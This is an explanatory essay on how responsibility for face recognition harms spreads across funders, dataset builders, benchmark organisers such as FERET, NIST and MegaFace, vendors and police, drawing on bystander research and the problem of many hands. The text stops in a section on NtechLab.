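# Diffusion of responsibility in computer vision: face recognition from academic benchmarks to surveillance products

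## How face recognition systems are built and how responsibility spreads among their builders

Face recognition is a branch of computer vision, the study of how computers can extract information from images. A face recognition system compares photographs of faces and estimates which of them show the same person. Travellers use it to pass through airports, phone owners to unlock their screens, and police forces to identify people caught on camera. Research began in the mid-1960s, when Woodrow Bledsoe of Panoramic Research, a company in Palo Alto, wrote a program that matched a photograph of a suspect to a book of mugshots. An undisclosed intelligence agency paid for the work.

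Few organisations build and use a face recognition system alone. One body pays for the research, another collects the photographs, a university group publishes the method, a company sells the product and a police department runs it. If the police then arrest the wrong person, each party can point to another that was more directly involved or had more power to prevent the harm. Social psychologists use *diffusion of responsibility* to mean that each person feels less obliged to act when others could also act. Political theorists speak of the *problem of many hands*, the difficulty of holding anyone to account for an outcome to which many people contributed. *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for the US Congress, lists among the open questions whether existing mechanisms are enough to determine who is accountable for the technology's use.

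### From a photograph to a match

*Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a study by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, divides a face recognition algorithm into a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds the face in an image, and the software crops and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels. The feature extractor, now a neural network, converts the pixels into a list of numbers called an *embedding* or template. The comparator computes a similarity score for two embeddings, which is high when they are close together.

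Most of the difficulty lies in the embedding. The network has to give nearly the same numbers to two photographs of one person, even if they differ in lighting, angle, expression and age, and different numbers to a photograph of someone else. Developers train it on photographs of tens of thousands to tens of millions of people. Google's FaceNet, in 2015, learned from sets of three photographs, two of one person and one of another. The people in the training photographs need not be people anyone will ever search for. The network learns from their faces which differences matter, so developers can use actors' portraits or family snapshots to help build a police tool.

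No score is conclusive, so somebody has to choose a *match threshold*, the score above which the system reports a match. A *false match* is a reported match between photographs of two different people. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer but causes the system to miss more true ones.

Face recognition software can do two jobs. *Verification* checks whether two photographs show the same person, as when a phone compares the face in front of it with its owner's. *Identification* searches a collection of photographs, the *gallery*, for the person in one photograph, the *probe*. At the same threshold, identification is far more prone to false matches than verification. Suppose that comparing photographs of two different people produces a false match with probability f, and that police search a gallery of N people for someone who is not in it. The search produces no false matches only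 if all N comparisons score below the threshold. If the comparisons are independent, that happens with probability (1 − f)^N, so the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − f)^N.

| People in the gallery | Chance of a false match if f is one in a million | Chance if f is one in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 1% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

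A false match rate of one in a million is low enough for a phone, which compares a face with one owner. A police force that searches a million faces at the same threshold should expect a false match in most searches for people who are not in the gallery. Headline accuracy figures usually don't measure these errors. The National Academies report that the leading algorithms of 2023 return the right entry in 99.9% of searches of a mugshot database of 12 million people, but that figure covers only searches for people who are in the database, using photographs taken under mostly ideal conditions. Accuracy falls sharply with worse photographs.

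The same formula appears in *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates*, a 2022 note from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests face recognition software. The formula applies to programs that run a search as N separate comparisons, as most do. A significant minority of programs adjust their scores so that false matches do not become more common as the gallery grows.

Even for the majority, the independence assumption is only approximate. All N comparisons use the same probe, so a blurred photograph that resembles many people can produce many false matches at once, and an identical twin in the gallery may well produce one at any usable threshold. The false match rate f also varies from pair to pair. NIST considers a simplified case in which false matches occur only within a demographic group, at an equal rate in every group. Suppose that rate is one in a million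 and the gallery holds 900,000 people from one group and 100,000 from another. A search for someone who is not in the gallery then has a 59% chance of a false match if the person belongs to the larger group and about 10% if they belong to the smaller one, although the software's error rate is the same for both. If police also search more often for members of the larger group, its share of the errors grows further.

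Some searches use no meaningful similarity threshold. The UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) describes two settings in a police search, one for how many top matches the system returns and one for how similar a face must be to appear among them. With the similarity setting at zero, the system returns the nearest faces in the gallery, however poor the resemblance. If the person being searched for is not in the gallery, every match is wrong, and only the person reviewing the list can catch the error.

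### The chain from funder to arrest

In *About Face*, Raji and Fried (2021) surveyed 133 face datasets made between 1976 and 2019 and found that a dataset's creators and funders strongly influenced the task it served. The US government supported face recognition from the start for criminal investigation and surveillance.

Dataset builders gather photographs of faces and label them with identities. In the early decades they recruited people to pose. After 2007, when the dataset Labeled Faces in the Wild showed the value of varied pictures from the web, many builders took images from search engines, YouTube and Flickr without the consent of the people in them. A builder can attach a *research-only licence*, which allows only non-commercial research. Other people can still copy the dataset, trim it or train a model on it, and these *derivatives* do not always carry the licence.

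Algorithm researchers design the network and the training procedure, then publish a paper and often the code. One party can hold several roles in building a system. In 2014, for example, Facebook researchers trained a network called DeepFace on their own company's photographs, with 800 to 1,200 pictures of each of 4,030 people. According to the National Academies, commercial suppliers largely replaced their hand-crafted methods with neural networks of this type over the following decade.

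DeepFace persuaded the field with its score on a *benchmark*, a fixed dataset and scoring rule that researchers use to compare methods. It reached 97.35% accuracy on Labeled Faces in the Wild, with 27% less error than the best earlier method. The organiser of a benchmark chooses the task, the faces and the measure of success, and so has considerable influence over what other researchers try to improve. Raji and Fried found that testers seldom considered whether the task itself could cause harm.

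The *vendor* turns a method into a product, trains or adapts a model, and recommends settings. Many vendors now sell access over the internet, so any programmer can build face recognition into an application the vendor never sees. Vendors rarely train on photographs from the place where a customer will use the system. The customer, or *deployer*, decides who goes into the gallery, whose photographs to search for, and often which threshold to apply. Finally, an official, such as a detective, decides whether a match justifies an arrest.

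This division of labour splits up knowledge as well as work, as the false match calculation shows. A vendor or benchmark organiser can measure f on test photographs, but only the deployer knows the quality of the probes, the mix of people in the gallery and N. The detective may know none of these figures, but has the case file and could check whether the suspect was in another city that day. Parties *upstream*, nearer to the research, affect every later use but see little of it, while those *downstream* deal with the particular person without knowing much about how the software works.

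At universities, a committee called an *institutional review board* (IRB) approves research on human subjects and is meant to protect the people being studied. Under the US regulations, known as the Common Rule, the board is not supposed to consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, so its task does not include protecting people whom police later misidentify with the resulting software. Some work with faces does not count as human subjects research at all. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) records that the agency's Research Protections Office reached that conclusion about its test of commercial algorithms.

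### Bystanders in separate rooms

Experiments in social psychology support the idea that responsibility weakens as people share it. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, set out to explain newspaper reports that 38 people had watched the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York without helping, an account that later researchers have questioned. They put each student alone in a small room with headphones and a microphone, supposedly to discuss personal problems with others over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned being prone to seizures and later, in growing distress, seemed to have one and begged for help. Only one microphone worked at a time, so the participant could not consult the other listeners or find out what they were doing.

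Of the participants who believed only they could hear the victim, 85% left the room to report the seizure before the recording cut off, about two minutes after it began. The share was 62% among those who believed one other person was listening, and 31% among those who believed four others were. Within the six minutes the experimenters allowed, everyone in the first group reported the seizure, compared with 62% in the last. The groups were small (13, 26 and 13 people), but the effect was large.

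Darley and Latané give several reasons why an onlooker may not help when others are present. The duty to help is shared among them, and so is the blame for not helping. An onlooker who cannot see the others may also assume that one of them has already acted. Indifference explains little, since many who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and later asked whether the victim was all right. Participants also said that the presence of others had not affected their behaviour, which the reporting rates contradict. People's own accounts of why they did not act on a problem are therefore weak evidence about the cause.

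What matters most to a victim is whether anyone helps. The experimenters calculated that chance as 1 − (1 − P)^n, where P is each person's chance of helping and n is the number of people. The false match calculation has the same form. If five listeners each have a 31% chance of acting, the victim has an 84% chance of getting help by the end of the fit, almost the same as the 85% chance with a single listener. But help was slower with the larger group. After 45 seconds, the lone listener had helped in about half the cases, while the estimated chance of help from a group of five was zero.

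Someone in a real crowd is more likely to help than the popular version of the bystander effect suggests. In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues examined security camera footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. At least one bystander stepped in to calm the conflict or help a victim in 90.9% of them, and each additional bystander multiplied the odds of intervention by about 1.1. This does not refute the laboratory result, because the study did not measure how each person would have behaved alone, and most individuals still did nothing. On average, 16 people were present and fewer than four intervened. But the findings do rule out inferring that nobody will try to stop a harm just because many people witness it.

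The builders of a face recognition system are more like the participants in the seizure experiment, who sat in separate rooms, than like bystanders on a street, because they often cannot see one another. A dataset builder may never learn which vendors trained on the photographs. Unlike either group, the builders act in sequence, sometimes years apart, and when the upstream parties make their choices, the harm is only a possibility and nobody is calling for help. They may also earn money or reputation by going ahead. Each party in the chain contributes part of what causes the harm, whereas the bystanders did not cause the seizure. Asking why nobody helped is therefore too lenient, and theories of blame are more useful for judging the builders.

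### Many hands and the excuses they allow

*Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) is the standard treatment of the problem of many hands. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. He rejected the two usual answers, blaming whoever is at the top and blaming everyone collectively. He argued for judging each person by a causal criterion (whether their act or omission contributed to the outcome) and a volitional criterion (whether they acted without ignorance or compulsion).

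Builders can offer an excuse under each criterion. The first, "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have," denies causation, and a researcher who releases a face dataset can often say it truthfully. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, replies that if the excuse works for one person, it works for every possible substitute, and then nobody is responsible for something that people plainly did. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present. The second excuse is ignorance, which he accepts only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Officials cannot plead ignorance if they should have known that a certain kind of mistake was probable, even if they did not foresee the particular instance. By this standard, a vendor that did not predict a particular man's arrest can still be partly responsible for it if the vendor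 had good reason to expect that some customers would treat weak matches as proof.

Thompson admits that investigators using his method may identify every individual fault and still find that the faults together fall far short of the harm. He proposes naming overseers in advance, with the independence and knowledge to monitor how an organisation works and recommend changes, so that someone can be held responsible for a later failure. This is easier inside one organisation than along a chain of separate ones, where no one has the authority to appoint the overseers.

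Computing brings further obstacles. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in a computerised society, and she returned to them as a co-author of Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*:

- Many hands: teams within a company write separate modules, which depend on other people's software and hardware, and nobody makes all the decisions.
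- Bugs: developers present errors as an unavoidable hazard of programming, for which no one is at fault.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine, which Nissenbaum compares to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- Ownership without liability: companies keep the rights to their software and disclaim responsibility for its effects in the terms of use.

Cooper and colleagues argue that machine learning makes the first two problems, many hands and bugs, worse. A developer who builds on a pre-trained model is using a component that many other people helped make. A false match need not be a bug, since the vendor can say that the system performed within its stated error rate. That may be true, but it doesn't explain who decided that the rate was acceptable for a gallery of a million people.

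Scholars disagree about whether these barriers can be removed. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through reused models as a technical problem that people can solve. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame*, which is mainly about autonomous AI agents, that some arrangements leave no actor who could be held accountable, whatever the effort, and that some organisations benefit from keeping them that way. For face recognition, Cooper and colleagues' view seems right in principle, because every stage has a person or an organisation that can answer questions. However, many of the 27 AI engineers whom Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* did not see such questions as theirs to address.

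Builders tend to omit *harm analysis*, which means working out who could be hurt by a dataset, method or product, how, and what would prevent it. *Deferral* means leaving that work to another party, either openly, through a licence or disclaimer, or by silence. Deferral is sometimes reasonable, since a detective knows things that a mathematician cannot, but only if the other party has the means and some reason to do the analysis. Judging an actual case therefore requires asking what each party controlled, what it could know at the time, what it said about harm, and to whom it left the analysis.

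## Government face datasets and vendor tests: FERET and NIST

In Woodrow Bledsoe's program of the mid-1960s, people did a step that a neural network now performs. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *In Memoriam Woodrow Wilson Bledsoe*, an operator used an electronic tablet to mark points on each photograph, such as the centres of the pupils and the corners of the eyes. From these points the computer calculated 20 distances, including the width of the mouth, and corrected them for the turn and tilt of the head. It then returned the mugshots with the most similar distances. Operators could process about 40 pictures an hour. Bledsoe measured success by the smallest share of the collection that the program could return while still including the right person.

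Bledsoe submitted his reports to the King-Hurley Research Group, which a Washington Post reporter identified in 1978 as a CIA front. The sponsor allowed little publicity, so he published little of the work, and few outsiders could question its purpose. *A Facial Recognition Project Report* (Bledsoe, 1963) proposed recognising clear photographs taken from a single angle. By March 1964 he had tried varied angles and lighting, and concluded that recognition for a large number of people was "beyond the state of the art". Peter Hart later continued the project at the Stanford Research Institute, where the computer consistently beat people at recognising faces in a set of more than 2,000 photographs.

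Bledsoe also learned that a program can do well on a test and still fail in practice. McCall's magazine hired him to read subscribers' addresses into a computer from prints made with metal plates. His program met the agreed error rate on sample data but failed on the real data, because the magazine had punched new addresses on top of old ones.

### The Defense Department's face database

By the early 1990s, researchers often reported recognising more than 95% of faces, but usually in collections of fewer than 50 people. Most groups used their own photographs, so nobody could tell whose method was better. In 1993 the US Defense Department's Counterdrug Technology Development Program Office began the Face Recognition Technology programme, or FERET, to fund new algorithms and compare them. NIST's *Face Recognition Technology (FERET)* gives the goal as automatic face recognition to "assist security,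 intelligence, and law enforcement personnel". Defense and law enforcement staff reviewed 24 proposals, and five teams won contracts, including groups at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Southern California. The programme cost more than $6.5 million.

Harry Wechsler of George Mason University and P. Jonathon Phillips of the Army Research Laboratory organised the collection of photographs. In 15 sessions between August 1993 and July 1996, they gathered 14,126 images of 1,199 people. Photographers took pictures of each person from several angles and asked for two expressions. Some people returned, in a few cases more than two years after their first sitting, which let researchers study for the first time how changes in appearance over a year or more affected recognition.

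*The FERET database and evaluation procedure for face-recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Wechsler and colleagues, 1998) describes tests in which researchers received one portion of the photographs to develop algorithms with, while another was held back so that nobody could prepare for the exact test images. The first test, in August 1994, used a gallery of just over 300 people. By September 1996, each algorithm had to compare 3,323 images with 3,816 others, a total of more than 12 million comparisons.

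When a person was in the gallery, the testers counted how often the right entry appeared among the top matches. In one test, MIT's algorithm put the right person first for 80% of probes and in the top ten for 87%. When a person was not in the gallery, they counted false alarms, or searches in which the algorithm still reported a match. Phillips and Wechsler's team pointed out that an algorithm that reports a match for every probe has a false alarm rate of 100%. So from the first test, FERET's organisers measured the kind of error that can lead police to the wrong person.

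Their paper presents false alarms as a trade-off against correct identifications, not as a possible harm to anyone. It lists among the benefits of testing "convincing evidence to potential users" that the technology can solve their problems. The Defense Department also paid to build the tested algorithms into real-time demonstration systems. More than 100 groups outside the programme received the development photographs. According to NIST, many of the participating algorithms became the foundation of commercial products.

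### What the early researchers expected

Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter who wrote a book on the history of face recognition, asked people who had worked on it in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s whether they had thought about a world where anyone could easily be identified by face. She told the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that they had found such a world impossible to imagine because computers were so bad at the task. The philosopher Heather Douglas suggested the term *technical sweetness* to her for the appeal of a puzzle that people want to solve without thinking through what will happen if they succeed.

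The researchers are right that the machines performed poorly. In the 1990s a documentary crew visited Matthew Turk at the MIT Media Lab, where he had a working system for recognising people in front of a television. Hill told Hendrix (2023), in *Your Face Belongs to Us*, that the crew sent in a dog and the system identified it as the only woman in the test group. Hill found that developers in those decades had repeatedly tested their programs on white men, and that the programs worked much worse on everyone else.

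But the systems' poor performance does not explain why researchers failed to consider police use. Bledsoe's sponsor had asked for a search of mugshots, and FERET's sponsor wanted a tool for police and intelligence officers. Anyone working on a FERET contract had good reason to know this. Funders pay for research because they hope it will succeed, so likely failure is a poor reason to ignore the consequences of success. By 1968, Hart's results had also shown that a computer could outperform people on a collection of about two thousand photographs, at least when human operators marked the features.

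The recollections are more persuasive about scale. A researcher in 1993 could hardly have foreseen a company copying billions of photographs from social media. Expecting police to search a collection of mugshots and sometimes get the wrong person took much less foresight. Thompson does not accept ignorance as an excuse if someone should have expected that *kind* of mistake. By this standard, FERET's researchers can plead ignorance of the mass copying but not of the police errors. The excuse is stronger for someone who worked only on a television that recognised its viewers, although Turk's laboratory also entered an algorithm in FERET.

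### The Super Bowl and the change in demand

The surveillance of crowds was a public controversy by 2001, when operators used face recognition on fans at the Super Bowl in Tampa, Florida, without telling them. The uproar over the "Snooper Bowl" was so great that one vendor told Hill he had expected to go out of business. After the attacks of 11 September, callers told the same vendor they wanted the technology in schools, shopping malls and airports.

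Better software probably doesn't explain such a quick reversal. Raji and Fried describe the commercial systems of that period as fragile and say they could fail because of a change in lighting, a new expression or a pair of glasses. Customers wanted security and were now willing to buy a technology that had been very hard to sell a few months before. Police forces began using face recognition in the early 2000s, mostly to search mugshots and, in some places, driving licence photographs.

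### How NIST tests an algorithm

Those buyers needed a way to compare products, and NIST had started its Face Recognition Vendor Test in 2000. Any organisation in the world can enter free of charge. An entrant must sign an agreement, write from an organisational email address and have a "non-trivial web presence" (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*).

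The test proceeds in several steps:

1. The developer trains an algorithm on its own data and sends NIST the software. NIST provides no training photographs.
2. NIST runs the software on a few images to confirm that it gives the same results as on the developer's computer, then measures its speed.
3. NIST runs the full test on its own machines, with photographs the developer has never seen. The software may not contact a server or adapt itself to the test data.
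4. NIST publishes the results under the developer's name.

A developer can normally enter once every four months. This limit saves computing time and makes it harder to tune an algorithm to the test through repeated attempts. NIST reports speed, memory use, and error rates for whole datasets, types of image and population groups.

The tests leave out much of what determines whether a search goes wrong. NIST tests prototypes, not the finished commercial products that contain them. In Biometric Update's *Face biometrics vendors Oosto and FaceTec identify limitations to NIST FRVTs*, the surveillance vendor Oosto points out that even the test's "wild" photographs are relatively clear and mostly at face level, and that the test does not include picking a person out of a crowd. NIST did complete a separate evaluation of faces in video in 2017. The ACLU of Florida adds that testers don't have the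 gallery a local police force will search and cannot account for the trouble officers have choosing among possible matches.

Vendors also decide whether to take part. The 2019 demographic study included Microsoft, the Chinese companies Hikvision, SenseTime and Tencent, and dozens of lesser-known video surveillance suppliers, according to *Federal study finds race, gender affect face-scanning tech*, an Associated Press report in the Star-Advertiser. Amazon, which was marketing face recognition to US police, did not participate because its cloud-based software did not work with NIST's procedures. Clearview AI submitted its algorithm only years after police had started using it.

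### Photographs from visa applicants and prisoners

The first vendor test used 13,872 images of about 1,462 people. By 2013, according to Raji and Fried, NIST was using 30.2 million images of 14.4 million people. FERET's method of inviting people to sit for a photographer could not have produced a collection that large. Instead, government agencies supplied photographs they already held. One early test used the State Department's archive of Mexican visa applicants, and the 2018 test used about 26 million FBI mugshots of 12 million people.

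Larger collections have a scientific benefit because testers cannot reliably measure a false match rate of one in a million with a few thousand comparisons, and they learn little about a search of 12 million people from a gallery of 300. But the people in the photographs had not volunteered to help develop face recognition. In March 2019 the researchers Os Keyes, Nikki Stevens and Jacqueline Wernimont criticised the practice in Slate. Biometric Update's *Researchers say NIST biometric datasets include images of vulnerable individuals* summarises their charge that the vendor test used images of exploited children and of visa applicants from Mexico and elsewhere without consent, and that NIST might be the worst offender.

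NIST has publicly defended its sources by describing how agencies obtained the photographs. In its demographic study, published that December, it describes the images as collected for "authorized travel, immigration or law enforcement processes". In a press release, NIST added that the team had used no images scraped from social media or taken from video surveillance. One stated purpose of the vendor tests is to help investigators identify exploited children, and NIST does not give developers the images of these children.

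Keeping the photographs inside the agency protects people better than releasing them to hundreds of laboratories, but it does not answer the objection about consent. A visa applicant has to provide a photograph to travel, and a prisoner has even less choice about a mugshot. Because NIST did not count the test as human subjects research, no review board had to consider whether these people should have a say in the reuse.

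### The demographic study of 2019

NIST used the same government photographs to measure whether error rates differed by sex, age, and race or country of birth, which vendors and police could not easily find out for themselves. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) tested 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people.

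False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. With good-quality photographs from applications for immigration benefits, the rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms from China, however, had low rates for East Asian faces. In US mugshots, the rates were highest for American Indians and elevated for African Americans and Asians. Women had more false matches than men, and children and elderly people had more than middle-aged adults. The rate of failing to match two photographs of the same person varied much less, usually by a factor below three.

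Grother and colleagues explain why many earlier studies missed the problem. Most systems apply one match threshold to everybody, but academic researchers usually fixed the false match rate for each group and then compared how many true matches the software missed. That method hides how much the false match rate varies between groups under a single threshold.

In identification, a hundredfold difference can raise the chance of a false match in a search of a million faces from 1% to 63%, assuming the comparisons are independent. However, the hundredfold gaps in the immigration photographs were between countries. Differences found in verification also usually, but not always, carry over to identification.

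For identification, NIST used 1.6 million FBI mugshots and found higher false match rates for African American women with most algorithms. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed no detectable difference in false matches between groups. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, emphasises this finding and argues that journalists and activists had misled the public by generalising from weaker algorithms. The point is fair for the best software, but it doesn't help someone whom police search for with an older or cheaper product. The title of Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers* indicates that the top of the ranking was a poor guide to what US agencies had bought.

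The study's timing matters at least as much as its results. According to NIST, nobody had previously examined demographic effects in one-to-many searches, although police had been running such searches since the early 2000s. NIST's mugshots came with labels for race, sex and age. An earlier study was probably not done mainly because no one with access to suitable data had made it a priority, and who the funders and customers were may help explain why.

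### What NIST leaves to the buyer

NIST says the tests help the US government and law enforcement agencies determine "where and how" they can best deploy face recognition, but this does not cover whether they should deploy it at all. In the demographic study, NIST notes that naming a commercial product implies neither endorsement nor that the product is the best available for the purpose. NIST did not investigate what caused the differences it measured, though it suggested that training data might be one reason.

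The study also excludes human review, the part of a police search on which an arrest may depend. When police search with the threshold at zero, it is left to the reviewer to decide whether any candidate is a match. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people often do this badly and that their accuracy varies with race and sex, but treat the interaction between reviewer and machine as "beyond the scope" of their work. NIST has studied trained forensic examiners separately. They did better than the control groups, and combining people with software gave the best results, but an ordinary detective may have had none of their training.

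NIST can give more specific advice when another agency asks for it. Romine, then director of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, testified to Congress in January 2020 in *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* that NIST was helping US Customs and Border Protection choose algorithms, thresholds and galleries for checking travellers. NIST therefore has relevant expertise, and its usual silence on fitness for a particular use reflects the limited scope of its public tests.

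Vendors nevertheless use the published scores to promote their products. The State Department chose software from the French company IDEMIA for screening passport applications and cited its accuracy in NIST's tests. The programme, now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, still has this commercial role, while a separate Face Analysis Technology Evaluation covers other tasks with face images. By January 2026, an Entrust algorithm had risen from 289th to 178th in one category of the verification ranking, and Biometric Update covered the rise favourably in *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE*. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) advertised its latest identification results as coming from one of the industry's most "operationally relevant" evaluations.

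Control over the technology was split, which made this reliance on scores convenient. The Defense Department set FERET's goal and paid for the algorithms. NIST chose the test faces and the measures of error, vendors chose the training data, and police departments chose the galleries, thresholds and reviewers. FERET's organisers could have attached conditions on later uses to their photographs. NIST's *Color FERET Database Release Agreement* bars researchers from redistributing the database or printing more than 15 of its images in a publication, but its listed restrictions do not cover what they do with algorithms developed on it. The agreement gives some protection to the people in the photographs but none to people the resulting software might misidentify.

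By 2019 NIST staff had written that a false match could lead to a false accusation, detention or deportation, and Romine told Congress that it could deprive someone of their liberty. But they left prevention to the buyer. The demographic study makes it "incumbent upon the system owner to know their algorithm" and recommends that owners measure its accuracy on their own images, perhaps with help from a testing laboratory. This is reasonable for a border agency with millions of labelled photographs and NIST's advice. A small police department is unlikely to have the data or the statisticians to follow the recommendation, and the vendor test does not require its supplier to do the work instead.

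## MegaFace: a university benchmark and the surveillance vendors that entered it

University researchers had no collection of government photographs like NIST's, so they built benchmarks from pictures on the web and let others download them. Companies selling face recognition later advertised their scores on these benchmarks.

### A test made of news photographs

Gary Huang and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts, Amherst, released Labeled Faces in the Wild in 2007. They ran a face detector over pictures from Yahoo News and labelled each face with a name. According to its home page, the collection has 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people, of whom 1,680 appear more than once. Most of the people in it are public figures.

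The benchmark tests verification, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. It uses 6,000 pairs of photographs, half of which match. The organisers divided the pairs into ten sets. Researchers tune their program on nine sets and test it on the tenth, then repeat this until every set has served as the test. The score is the average share of pairs the program gets right.

*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) reports that the best score in 2010 was 84.5%, even for programs that could train on outside photographs. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (Kemelmacher-Shlizerman, Seitz and colleagues) reports that by 2015 eleven methods had scored above 99%, and the best had reached 99.77%, or about 14 mistakes in 6,000 pairs. At least five pairs were mislabeled, so the benchmark could barely separate the best programs any more.

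A near-perfect score is weak evidence of how a program would perform in a police search. The organisers paired strangers at random, and most strangers look nothing alike. There are also only 3,000 such pairs, so a program that wrongly matched none of them could still have a false match rate as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a search of a million people would produce about 1,000 false matches.

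Vendors advertised their scores, which were close to 100%. The benchmark was free to use, and a university had designed it. Peng and colleagues found that commercial systems accounted for only 3 of the 38 results added to its website before 2014, but 41 of the 49 added after 2016.

In 2019 the organisers added a disclaimer to the site, warning that verification results are a poor guide to identification and that the dataset has very few children, relatively few women and almost nobody from many ethnic groups. They wrote that they had published the dataset to help researchers, not for "a thorough vetting of commercial algorithms before deployment". *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), a proposal for documenting datasets, had already included a sample sheet that advised against using the faces for high-stakes tasks.

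The disclaimer was accurate but late. The dataset's composition had not changed since 2007, and the site's log shows that the organisers posted results from the vendors VisionLabs, Aurora and Face++ in the first three months of 2014. Peng and colleagues point out that the warning also had no legal force, because the organisers had never issued a licence. A program that was right 84.5% of the time was hardly a product, and the organisers could not have known in 2007 how well the benchmark would work, but by 2014 they could see that vendors were using it.

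### A million strangers

Ira Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and Steven Seitz, computer scientists at the University of Washington, set out to make a harder test, and were open about having police searches in mind. In their paper, they ask whether face recognition is really solved and note that it had failed to help police find the Boston Marathon bomber. The university's June 2016 press release gave another example, in which police have one photograph of a suspect and look through images from a subway platform or airport.

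The Washington team needed a million faces, and there were not enough celebrities to supply them, so it used a research collection of about 100 million pictures that Yahoo, which then owned the photo-sharing site Flickr, had released in 2014. Flickr users had posted the pictures under *Creative Commons* licences, which let other people reuse a picture, often with conditions. The team's software went through about 500,000 Flickr accounts in rotation, taking the first photograph with a large enough face from each, then the second, and so on. It treated the faces in a group picture as different people. The first MegaFace dataset, released in 2015, had about 1 million photographs of an estimated 690,572 people.

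These people served as *distractors*, among whom a program had to find someone else. For the main test, the organisers took 80 celebrities with 50 photographs each from another dataset. They put one picture of a celebrity into a gallery of distractors, used the other 49 as probes, and counted how often the program ranked the right picture first. They repeated this for each picture and for galleries of ten to a million distractors. A second test used 975 photographs of 82 people at different ages.

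Suppose each distractor, a photograph of a random stranger, has probability p of resembling the probe more than the person's own photograph does. If the comparisons are independent, the right photograph ranks first against N distractors with probability (1 − p)^N. With ten distractors, a program succeeds 95% of the time even if p is one in 200. With a million, p must be about one in 3.2 million for the program to succeed 73% of the time. Real scores fall more gradually than this formula suggests as distractors are added, because p is tiny for a sharp frontal photograph and much larger for a poor one.

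More than 100 groups registered, but only five submitted complete results within the three weeks allowed. With a million distractors, they ranked the right photograph first at these rates:

| Entry | Training photographs | Celebrities | People at different ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| NtechLab (Russia), large model | 18.4 million | 73.3% | 52.7% |
| Google, FaceNet | over 500 million | 70.5% | 74.6% |
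| FaceAll (Beijing) | 838,776 | 64.8% | 25.0% |
| BareBonesFR (university group) | 365,495 | 59.4% | 12.3% |
| NtechLab, small model | 494,414 | 58.2% | 29.2% |
| 3DiVi | 240,000 | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The results make a good case for open benchmarks, because a customer could not have learned them by comparing vendors' advertised scores. Programs that scored above 95% on Labeled Faces in the Wild lost between a quarter and two-thirds of their accuracy when they had to search a large gallery. They did worse on children than on adults, and worse when the probe and gallery pictures showed the head at different angles. The differences between programs at different angles were small with 1,000 distractors but obvious with a million.

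In the main test, the person being searched for was always in the gallery, so the test could not measure how often a program falsely matched someone who was absent, an error that FERET's organisers had counted 20 years earlier. Kemelmacher-Shlizerman and colleagues partly addressed this with a verification test on 4 billion pairs of different people. They concluded that at this scale only false match rates of one in 100,000 or one in a million are meaningful.

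The university could have made the same measurements the way NIST does, by having developers submit their software and running it on the photographs itself. That would have required far more staff and computers, and researchers could not have examined the pictures on which their programs failed. Distributing the photographs avoided both problems, which benefited the researchers but put the people in the photographs at risk.

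### From test set to training set

A training set has to be distributed, because developers need copies of the photographs to train a network on them. In 2016 the Washington team prepared one. Google and Facebook had enormous private collections, and the team wanted to give everyone else something similar. Nech and Kemelmacher-Shlizerman also had buyers in mind. In *Level Playing Field for Million Scale Face Recognition* (2017), they wrote that someone building an application needs to know which algorithm is better to "implement or buy".

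This second dataset needed several pictures of each person, and nobody had labelled the Flickr faces. The team collected 40 million faces from 130,154 accounts and used an existing face recognition program to sort them, one account at a time. The program linked two faces from different photographs if their embeddings were close relative to others in that account. It kept each group of at least three linked faces as one person. After further cleaning, the dataset contained 4,753,320 faces of 672,057 people. Unlike the celebrities in other public datasets, most were private individuals, and many were children.

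Entrants in a new contest could train only on these photographs. The winner identified 75.8% of celebrities among a million distractors, slightly more than the 75.1% that the company Vocord had achieved with private training data in the first contest. 3DiVi's score rose from 33.7% to 57.0%. The Japanese vendor NEC also entered. So companies trained face recognition models on Flickr users' family pictures, at least for the contest. The published results do not show whether those models became products.

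### NtechLab, FindFace and the Moscow cameras

NtechLab was a new company when it beat Google on the celebrity test in 2015. Identity Week, a trade publication, reported that it had overtaken more than 100 competing programs, although the organisers' paper has results from only four other groups. Identity Week also left out the test on people of different ages, which Google won by 22 percentage points. NtechLab's founder, Artem Kukharenko, told Russian media that he was planning mass-market products and considering outside investment. One idea was a dating service where people could search for someone with particular features.

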